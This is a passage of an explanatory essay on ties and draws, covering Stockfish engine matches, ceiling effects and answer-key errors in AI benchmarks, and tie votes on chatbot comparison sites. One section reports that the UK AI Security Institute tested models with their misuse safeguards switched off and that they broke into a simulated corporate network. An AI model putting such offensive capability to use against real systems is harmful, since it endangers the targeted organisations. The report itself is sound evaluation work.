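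An eightfold advantage in computation multiplied the pair odds by 86 in the fast games and by 37 in the slow ones, which corresponds to values of 2.1 and 1.7 for the decisiveness exponent from the first section. If the expected score is treated as a chance of winning, the exponents are 0.34 and 0.18. At the slower speed, computation was therefore still highly decisive when measured by pair odds, but the outcome was close to chance when measured by expected score.

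At the slower speed, a given multiple of compute shifted the odds less than it did in the fast games, but Stockfish 17's better software gave it a larger advantage when both engines had the same time. The developers also calculated how much more time Stockfish 14 would need to play level with Stockfish 17, a measure that doesn't depend on how ratings are defined. They estimated about six times as much in the fast games and 16 times as much in the slow ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 14 was still behind with eight times as much.

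Part of that increase occurs because extra time helps less in slow games. If Stockfish 17's lead on the pair scale had stayed at 155 points, Stockfish 14 would have needed about eight times as long to catch up. The rest occurs because the lead grew. VandeVondele (2024) used the smaller figure when he announced Stockfish 17 in *Dev Builds » 20240906-1453*, telling users of version 14 that they could now analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality.

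An older pair of tests isolates the effect of computation more cleanly, because both sides were the same version of Stockfish. One copy ran on eight processor threads and the other on one. In fast games the eight-thread copy won 1,606, lost 15 and drew 540, for an Elo lead of 327 points. In games six times as long it won 476, lost three and drew 521, and its lead fell to 179. Its win-to-loss odds were 107 to 1 in the first match and 159 to 1 in the second. With only 18 losses in total, the apparent rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the steep fall in odds that one might expect from the Elo figures.

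Elo leads also shrink with more thinking time when engines play many different opponents. On the rating list of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 17 is 113 points ahead of Stockfish 14 at the shortest time setting, 61 ahead at the next and 75 ahead at the longest. Stockfish 18, from 2026, leads Stockfish 10, from 2018, by 424 points at the shortest setting and 272 at the longest.

When both engines had equal time, Stockfish 17's Elo lead from unbalanced openings was practically the same at both speeds, 165 and 164 points, whereas its lead from balanced openings fell by a third at the slower speed. Whether the Elo gap between the two engines narrows with thinking time therefore depends on which set of openings is used.

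The developers describe the pair rating as nearly independent of the openings. In the slow games, where Stockfish 14 had extra time, the two sets of openings did give results within about two points of each other. The description is less accurate for the fast games with equal time, where the odds were twice as high from unbalanced openings. Even so, Stockfish 17's odds improved in the slow games with both sets of openings.

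### Playing on until somebody wins

Whether the expected score or the odds matter more in practice depends on what happens after a draw. In the early nineteenth century, chess players often just played again. Edwards works out the consequences while reconstructing a contest in Paris in 1821 between three leading players, for which only the overall results survive. If a side wins a single game with probability p and draws with probability d, its chance of eventually winning is

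p + dp + d²p + … = p / (1 − d).

The first term covers a win in the first game, the second covers a draw followed by a win, and so on. The sum, p/(1 − d), is the side's share of the decisive games. With odds of 5.2 to 1, that share is 5.2/6.2, or 84%, at any draw rate.

Draws only lengthen the wait for a decisive game. At a draw rate of d, that wait averages 1 / (1 − d) games, or 1.4 at 27% and 8.4 at 88%. In a match to three wins, the stronger side wins 97% of the time at either draw rate, but the match lasts about five games on average at the lower rate and 29 at the higher.

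These results assume that the players' chances stay the same from game to game and that both can keep playing for as long as it takes. If they play only once, the weaker side avoids defeat 39% of the time when the draw rate is 27%, and 90% of the time when it is 88%.

A match with a fixed number of games falls between these extremes. After n games, the stronger side's average lead in wins over losses is n times the margin. The lead varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(n × (decisive share − margin²)). For the stronger side to be ahead with 95% probability, its average lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

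n ≈ 2.71 × (decisive share − margin²) / margin².

At a draw rate of 27%, the margin is 0.495 and the decisive share is 0.731, so the formula gives about five games. At 88%, the margin is 0.081 and the decisive share is 0.120, so it gives about 47 games. This approximation is rough for short matches and leaves out the chance that a match ends exactly level. Counting every possible result gives eight games at the 27% draw rate and about 55 at 88%.

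Both matches have roughly the same number of decisive games, about six in the first and six or seven in the second. Draws add almost no information about which side is stronger, so the players have to continue until there are enough decisive games. In a match of only ten games at the higher draw rate, the stronger side finishes ahead 58% of the time, level 34% and behind 7%.

Engine testers face the same problem on a much larger scale, because successive versions differ far less in strength. According to Stockfish's documentation, an accurate Elo comparison between top engines typically takes tens of thousands of games. The developers reduce the number needed by analysing games in pairs. *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that a model with five possible results for each pair needs substantially fewer games than one that scores each game separately as a win, draw or loss. The developers also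 use "normalized Elo", a different unit from the pair rating, to set the pass mark for a proposed change to the engine. With this unit, the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate or the choice of openings.

### Should a rating count draws?

Some engine enthusiasts have proposed leaving draws out of ratings. In the TalkChess discussion *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Blass (2021) suggested treating a drawn game as unfinished and having the engines play another game at the same speed. A rating that ignores draws is exactly right for a contest with that rule.

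Larry Kaufman, one of the developers of the engine Komodo, replied that such ratings already had a name, "WILO", for wins and losses. He thought their main advantage was that an engine's gains don't shrink when games get longer, and might even grow. The later matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 support him on the gap between versions, which grew on the pair scale. But the value of extra thinking time fell on that scale, though by much less than in Elo.

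Kaufman's rule of thumb for estimating the Elo gain without draws is to start the games from positions close to the border between a win and a draw, calculate the gain in the usual way, and double it. Davidson's model shows why this works. If equal engines draw half their games from such positions, the draw parameter is 2, which makes the Elo difference exactly half what it would be without draws. In the earlier table, for example, the difference is 143 points instead of 286.

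The best argument for counting draws is that they are evidence of the players' relative strength. In Edwards's example, one player has beaten another 15 times and lost 4 times. That record suggests a clear difference in strength, but the difference would seem smaller if a long run of draws had come before each decisive game, because most of the time neither player could beat the other.

He also discusses an objection to Davidson's model from the statistician H. A. David. Suppose one player beats another by 48 points to 24. With no draws, the model rates the winner as twice as strong. If the same score came from 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, the model rates the winner as four times as strong. David and Edwards find it odd that identical scores lead to such different ratings.

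Edwards first tried a model in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their expected scores. In a tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, this model could rank two players in the opposite order to their total scores, a flaw that Davidson's model avoids. He finally recommends estimating strengths first, counting each draw as half a win, and only then fitting a draw parameter. That way, the number of draws can affect the strengths only through the scores.

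Edwards's reasoning is persuasive for players who still often make losing mistakes, since a long series of draws between them probably means that they are well matched. The argument is much weaker near the ceiling. In the slow games from balanced openings, 62% of the game pairs between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 were level, yet the older engine would have needed about 16 times as much computation to match the newer one. The draws showed that the starting positions were easy to hold, but were little evidence of how similar the engines were.

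Ignoring draws also makes a dominant engine's rating less precise, because the rating then depends on its few losses. In the same TalkChess discussion, the programmer Ed Schröder posted a rating list calculated without draws. Stockfish 13 was at the top with 1,157 wins and 46 losses, and its margin of error was 51 points. Halogen 10, a weaker engine with 955 wins and 529 losses, had a margin of 14 points. A development version of Stockfish that had lost 20 games had a margin of 83 points.

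If an engine never loses, its win-to-loss odds have no finite value. This happened in Bicknell's match between 60-thread and one-thread copies of an engine, where the 60-thread copy had an Elo lead of 32 points but lost no games.

For these reasons, Stockfish's announcements give both kinds of figure. Version 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost. Version 17.1, a smaller update, gained up to 20 points, with a pair ratio close to two. A user needs the Elo figure to predict how many more points the new version will score in a long match, while the pair ratio is more useful for predicting which version will win a pair that isn't tied.

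## How AI benchmarks stop telling models apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that AI models attempt separately, and its main result is usually the percentage each model gets right. Comparing two models task by task turns a benchmark into a match. A model wins a task if it succeeds and the other fails. The two tie if both succeed or both fail, so they tie on almost every task when both are good enough.

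### The same gap on three tests

Suppose model A solves 99% of the tasks in a test and model B solves 95%, and their results are independent, meaning B is no more likely than usual to fail on the tasks that A fails. Both succeed on 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of tasks and both fail on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, so they tie on 94.1%. A alone succeeds on 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95%, and B alone on 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95%. A's score is only four percentage points higher, but A wins 5.2 times as often as it loses.

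The table compares this test with two harder ones on which A has the same odds.

| Test | A solves | B solves | Ties | A alone succeeds | B alone succeeds | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 95% | 94.1% | 4.95% | 0.95% | 4 points |
| Medium | 69.5% | 30.5% | 42.4% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 39 points |
| Very hard | 5% | 1% | 94.1% | 4.95% | 0.95% | 4 points |

From the scores alone, the models would seem nearly equal on the easy test and very unequal on the medium one. The very hard test also hides the gap between them, because they all do about equally badly on it.

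Near the ceiling, the odds are close to the ratio of the failure rates, which on the easy test are 5% for B and 1% for A. Choosing A for a single task makes little difference, since B would probably succeed too. But a company that runs 10,000 such tasks has to find and fix about 500 failures with B and only about 100 with A, and the difference grows in long tasks where one failed step ruins the result.

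### Why difficulty cancels out

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, explains why the odds can stay the same while the scores change so much. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − b). A's win-to-loss odds on a task are its odds of success divided by B's:

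e^(θA − b) / e^(θB − b) = e^(θA − θB).

The difficulty b appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. A harder task cuts both models' odds of success by the same factor, so the ratio of those odds depends only on the gap in ability. A test can therefore mix easy and hard tasks without changing the odds of a win against a loss, as long as testers count wins and losses task by task.

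Ties between two systems are rarest when a task's difficulty lies midway between their abilities, and become more common as tasks get easier or harder. In Davidson's model, the draw parameter is 2 on the medium test and 43 on the other two.

Difficulty also determines how much a tester can learn about a model's ability from a task. The usual measure, called information, is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%, and falls to 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. One task that a model has an even chance of solving provides about as much information as 25 tasks that it solves 99% of the time, because the tester could already predict nearly all of those successes. By the approximation used earlier for chess matches, A needs roughly 100 tasks from the easy test to finish ahead of B with 95% probability, but only about eight from the medium test.

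### Related tasks and lucky guesses

Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the assumption of independence is usually wrong. If A failed only on tasks that B also failed, A would win 4% of the easy test, B would win none, and they would tie on 96%. If they never failed on the same task, A would win 5%, B would win 1%, and they would tie on 94%. With scores of 99% and 95%, the tie rate must therefore be between 94% and 96%, but A's odds of winning a task that isn't tied could be anything from 5 to 1 upwards.

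Differences in task difficulty produce this kind of overlap even when the Rasch model holds for every task. Suppose a tester adds to the medium test an equal number of tasks that both models always solve. The totals become 85% and 65%. Those totals give odds of 3 to 1 if the models' results are assumed to be independent, but counting the individual tasks still gives 5.2 to 1. Calculating the odds correctly therefore requires each model's result on each task, which many leaderboards don't publish.

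In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. They chose the models so that no two had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers, but the most similar pair still had a correlation of 0.78. The models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to leading commercial systems, yet on 8% of the questions every model that generates text gave the same answer, usually the right one. Any two of these text-generating models therefore tie on those questions.

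The cancellation fails at the bottom of the scale if models can guess. If the very hard test offered four options per question and the models guessed whenever they didn't know, A would score 28.8% and B 25.8%. Most of their wins would then be lucky guesses, and A's odds would be about 1.2 to 1 instead of 5.2 to 1.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty marking

Marking errors have a similar effect at the top of the scale, but how much they distort the odds depends on whether the same errors affect both models. If the answer key is wrong on 4% of questions, two models that answer those questions correctly both lose the points, so the questions are ties and the odds barely change. Even if every wrong answer to those questions matched the faulty key, A's odds on the easy test would fall only from 5.2 to 4.3.

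Erratic marking does much more harm. Suppose a marker rejects 4% of correct solutions at random, separately for each model. A then scores 95.0% and B 91.2%, so A still leads by almost four points. But A's odds on decisive tasks fall to 1.8 to 1, because most of B's wins are now tasks where the marker rejected A's correct solution. There are fewer ties than before, but the extra decisive tasks are mostly noise.

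Land and Bikel looked for wrong keys with an extension of the Rasch model. For each question, their formula for the chance that a model gives the keyed answer is

c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is the chance of matching the answer key by luck, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and d is the question's ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. Each question was fitted twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the version with d = 0 fitted better, stronger models were less likely to agree with the key, which suggests the key was wrong.

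The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions left after uninformative ones were dropped. GPT-5.4 then combined the assessments of several strong models and judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. These rates imply that 6% or 7% of the 19,164 questions had no reliable answer key. Because AI models supplied both the evidence and the verdicts, the method would miss questions on which the models make the same mistake as the answer key.

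Many of the errors were copied unchecked from older benchmarks. Other questions had two equally good answers. The preferred response to one question on business etiquette in Japan claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Errors in answer keys can also put the wrong model ahead. Land and Bikel found that one highly ranked reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the keys that looked wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have seen those keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it to this sort of benchmark.

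The better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 4% of questions and a model is right on 99%, the key causes about four-fifths of the model's apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a smaller effect in image recognition. On one difficult test, accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. For the five most accurate models, between 31% and 37% of errors were on images that the study's judges considered mislabelled. On another test, ImageNet-A, the judges' corrections raised the best score by only 0.4 points, but the judges missed almost all the label errors that a separate annotator found there.

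A plateau below 100% is therefore poor evidence of a limit on ability. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The curve levelled off near 95%, and he concluded that extra computation was bringing vanishing returns. But any curve of accuracy against compute has to flatten somewhere below 100%, and Land and Bikel list MMLU-Pro among the sources of inherited answer-key errors. Shukla estimates that raising the score from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute. The gain is only five points, but it halves the errors and roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer.

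### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, made the most systematic attempt to measure saturation. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models have statistically indistinguishable scores that are close to the highest shown to be achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far from that ceiling, they call it stagnated. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

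Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions, and n is the number of questions, then

uncertainty = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ],

R = (s₁ − s₅) / uncertainty, and

index = e^(−R²).

The index is near 1 when the top five models are bunched together and near 0 when they are well separated. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth scored 98.2%. The uncertainty is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

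The team applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 190 that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those in regular use with adequate documentation and leaderboards. They then added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps. The benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old. Twenty-nine had an index of at least 0.7, which the team classes as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9, which it classes as very high.

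Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% had a high saturation index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though that trend on its own was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions had lower indices. Citation counts made no clear difference once age was accounted for, and neither did using multiple-choice rather than free-form answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

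The definition requires scores near a ceiling, but the formula for the index doesn't include one. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. The count of 29 therefore includes benchmarks on which models may still have plenty of room to improve.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) used the same index to compare types of task. Mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had top scores near 100%. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of them had a high index. Majumdar attributes this to prompts that often leave out information that determines the best answer, such as the reader's taste, so no model can be fully reliable however much compute it uses. Giving the model a relevant document, for example,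 can supply some of the missing information, but differences in taste would remain. The explanation is plausible, but markers who can't distinguish good writing from slightly better writing would produce the same pattern.

The index is also very sensitive to how it counts questions. The ordinary formula for sampling error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. As a result, 500 questions count as about 22. The last column of the table shows the index recalculated for their five worked cases with every question counted in full.

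| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model | Published index | Index with all questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Using the full count probably makes benchmarks look more precise than they are, because it accounts for the luck of which questions were included but not for differences in prompts and settings. Using the square root is a rough way to be more cautious. In the paper's sensitivity check, switching to the full count changed the ranking of benchmarks little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are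 saturated. The finding that larger tests are less saturated is also partly built into the index, because a larger n lowers it even if the models' scores stay the same.

### Replacing worn-out tests

When a benchmark saturates, test makers usually replace it with a harder one, much as chess organisers turned to unbalanced openings. Faulty marking can also make a benchmark stop being useful before models reach 100%, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the benchmark's automatic checks reject working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect whether models saw the software in training. According to a September 2026 page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value.

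In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades code changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In a comparison that Anthropic published the next month, the best score was 49.1%, close to the 50% success rate at which a task gives the most information about a model's ability.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, have also risen quickly. Its makers reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.2% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model using tools. The makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

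ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve all the games and that leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, is also near its ceiling. Faisal reports that the winning score in its annual competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

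The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much these features helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test's setup also determines how well it separates competitors. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for one model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

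| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

On the standard setup, the model scored 24 points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort, and each step up in effort raised the score. On the adapted setup, all four scores were within 1.5 points of each other, and their order no longer followed the level of effort. More effort cost less on both setups, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

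Comparisons between companies also have to use the same setup. In two posts of November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave scores on the standard setup of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup, so comparing that score with Fable's 79% would wrongly put Astra ahead.

Test makers can also rebuild a benchmark from newer material. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, the model of that name scored 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench but 39% on a version that used only software flaws from the previous three months. The new problems may be harder, or some of the old ones may have been in the model's training data.

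### Cost and speed when success rates tie

Two models that solve everything may still differ in speed and cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated computer networks, and its hardest one, Zero Energy, represents a well-protected company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't describe the public versions.

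Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to last much longer.

Success rates alone can't rank the two newer models, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its own. That is too few runs to show that either is perfect, since a model that fails one time in five would still succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

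The measured gap between GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, Astra scored 100% on two sets of individual tasks, while Sol scored 94% on one and 85% on the other, so Sol looked only somewhat weaker. On AISI's network, Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did. On a third set of Irregular's tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Both models had ample room to do better there, so that near-tie is much stronger evidence of similar ability than two scores of 100% would be.

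Cost and speed have no maximum score, so they can still separate models whose success rates are equal. For this reason, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, treating efficiency as part of what it measures. However, dollar costs are an imperfect guide to ability because they depend on developers' prices as well as on the computation a model uses.

How much such a difference matters depends on the contest. An attacker who can afford $168 can usually afford $429, so the saving would rarely change the outcome, but the shorter time might. A defender who needed 24 hours to notice and stop an intrusion would be in time to stop the median run of GPT-6 Astra but nearly nine hours too late to stop that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

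## What ties mean when people compare chatbots

Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so a benchmark with an answer key can't score them. Comparison sites rank models on such requests by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, now renamed Arena.

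A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting with one of four buttons. Two of them pick a winner, one records a tie, and one, "both are bad", rejects both answers. Only after the vote does the site reveal the models' names. The site chooses the pairs, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that most models have about the same chance of appearing, but new and leading ones appear more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the public ranking.

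Two of the four buttons leave the contest without a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ordinary ties made up 18.7% of them and "both are bad" 17.0%, so about 36% of contests had no winner. An ordinary tie may mean that both answers were as good as the voter needed, which is a kind of ceiling, while "both are bad" means that both models failed, as they might on a very hard test. Voters rejected both answers in 20.4% of contests between the weakest third of pairs and 14.5% of those between the strongest third.

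### How ties enter the ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. That model has no place for ties, so anyone who uses it must either split each tie between the two sides or leave it out. Usually each side gets half a win, and Chen and colleagues do this for both "tie" and "both are bad" votes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a data set of Arena votes, gives half a point for a tie but nothing for "both are bad". MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, from a smaller comparison site, leaves ties out of its win rates.

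Counting a tie as half a win pulls the two ratings together. The Elo system updates a rating after each contest by the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score),

where a tie counts as ½ and K sets the size of the step. If the favourite is 100 points ahead, its expected score is 0.64. With K at 32, a tie costs it 4.5 points and gives the other model 4.5, even if the prompt asked only for the capital of France.

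LMArena published the program behind the current rankings in *Arena-Rank*. The program fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together and can adjust for features such as an answer's style. The announcement does not describe a separate draw parameter like the one in Davidson's model, or how the program scores a tie.

Some of Arena's newer votes can't be ties. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into contests between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started counting the results. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users in these sessions can skip the vote and the site discards the skips, so every remaining vote has a winner. The overall tie rate should therefore have fallen for a reason unrelated to the models. These users also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.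 Arena corrects the ratings for both preferences.

Arena also describes models as tied when it can't be sure which one ranks higher. It uses the margins of error of all the ratings to give each model a range of possible ranks, and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap. In an example using votes released in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 1,079, with a margin of error from 1,073 to 1,086. By Arena's rule, its rank could have been anything from second to ninth or lower. More votes would narrow that range but wouldn't make individual contests more decisive.

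### Ties on easy questions

A rating system that moves two models' ratings closer together after a tie assumes the tie is evidence that they are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of votes from the site. The largest had 106,000 votes on 55 text models. The others had 24,000 votes on 13 models that search the web and 30,000 on 17 models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties.

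The researchers went through the votes in date order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. They predicted a tie whenever the two models' chances of winning differed by less than a threshold, which they tuned on the first 5% of the votes. Then they repeated the process, still predicting every result, including ties, but leaving the ratings unchanged after each tie.

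The table shows the share of correct predictions in the two smaller sets, with and without rating updates after ties, and the average relative gain across all three sets. Glicko-2 and TrueSkill are rating systems that also track how uncertain each rating is.

| Rating system | Search models, with and without | Image models, with and without | Average relative gain, all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
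| Elo | 43.9%, 45.0% | 42.8%, 45.1% | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 46.3%, 47.3% | 47.0%, 47.5% | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0%, 47.9% | 46.9%, 47.0% | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.9%, 46.9% | 47.2%, 47.5% | 0.5% |

The gains are small, at most about two percentage points in these sets, but surprising, because discarding a third of the data would normally make predictions worse. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. Ignoring ties also gave a better combination of accuracy on ties and on decisive votes at every threshold, so the gain did not come from sacrificing accuracy on ties.

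To find out what produces ties, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 of the text contests for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0, such as factual questions with one right answer. If 35% of contests normally end in a tie, 48% would do so on prompts with a difficulty of 0. Prompts in the middle of either scale showed no clear difference, while the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties than average.

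The tie rate hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of contests with the widest rating gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

Such ties often show that a question was easy, not that the models are equal, as the Rasch model would also suggest. The finding about close ratings is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Davidson's model, in which ties do depend on relative strength, also predicts only a small effect at the rating gaps common between chatbots. If equal models tie 36% of the time, it predicts ties 35% of the time for models 100 points apart and 32% for models 200 points apart. The results for predictions and for easy prompts are better evidence.

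GPT-4.1 may rate a prompt as easy because it can answer it, and Tang and colleagues don't report checking its difficulty ratings against people's. They also don't say whether their ties include votes for "both are bad". Their tie share of 30% to 40% suggests that those votes are included, because ordinary ties alone were under 19% of the votes that Chen and colleagues examined. If so, the link between easy prompts and ordinary ties is probably stronger than the risk ratio of 1.37 suggests, because people reject both answers less often on simple prompts and the extra ties there must therefore be ordinary ones.

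The models are also old, from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. More prompts are easy for current models, so ties of this kind should have become more common if people still ask the same sorts of questions. But people may well have moved on to harder ones.

On a site with many votes, how ties are treated has little effect on the overall order. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their ratings without ties, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the old ones. But their 129 models ranged from small early chatbots to the best of 2024, and a correlation across such a wide range could hide changes among the top few.

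### Voters who become harder to please

People's standards for a good answer can also change. Chen and colleagues looked for such a change in votes on models that stayed the same, either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or models whose weights are public. This restriction left 1.26 million votes on 2,231 pairs. If verdicts on an unchanged pair shift, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or the website.

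For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ordinary ties stayed flat, so the share of decisive votes fell. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the decisive votes throughout 2024, with no trend.

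Much of the study tries to rule out other causes. The rise was almost as large after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and it was 1.30 points a month on simple English prompts. It also appeared in periods when the website's design didn't change. Voters who stayed for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Nearly all models showed the drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated it from other models' contests and subtracted it, the average rise for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

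The evidence that voters changed is strong, but how fast they changed is less certain. Estimates from different subsets range from about 1 to 2.6 points a month, and 92% of the votes date from 2024. The log identifies voters by network address and contains no text, so people may have asked harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels missed. It also can't show whether voters expected more from answers or became better at noticing flaws.

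The standard for an acceptable chatbot answer rose roughly as fast as the chatbots improved, whereas the best possible result in chess or on a fixed test doesn't change. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from the end of the period would score about 78% against a typical one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of contests in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A ceiling set by users' expectations may therefore keep rising as models improve. If it does, users will become less satisfied with a model that its company stops improving. Standards might rise more slowly if progress slowed, but we can't tell from data that end in August 2024.

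A rating gap can also shrink when voters become pickier, even if neither model has changed. Suppose the stronger model wins 66.5% of the decisive votes, and the decisive share falls from 70% to 56%, which is about the average fall that Chen and colleagues measured over the first seven and a half months of 2024. If a vote for neither model counts as half a win for each, the Elo difference drops from 82 points to 65, although the win-to-loss odds stay at 2 to 1. The same arithmetic applies in chess, but there the extra draws occur because both players have become too good to lose, while here the extra ties occur because more answers from both models fall short.

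### Telling the leading models apart

Nobody appears to have published a series of tie rates for the leading models, or one for the whole site that continues past August 2024. It is therefore unknown whether voters find the best chatbots harder to choose between than they used to. Newer figures would also be hard to compare with older ones, because Arena began counting contests without a tie option in 2026.

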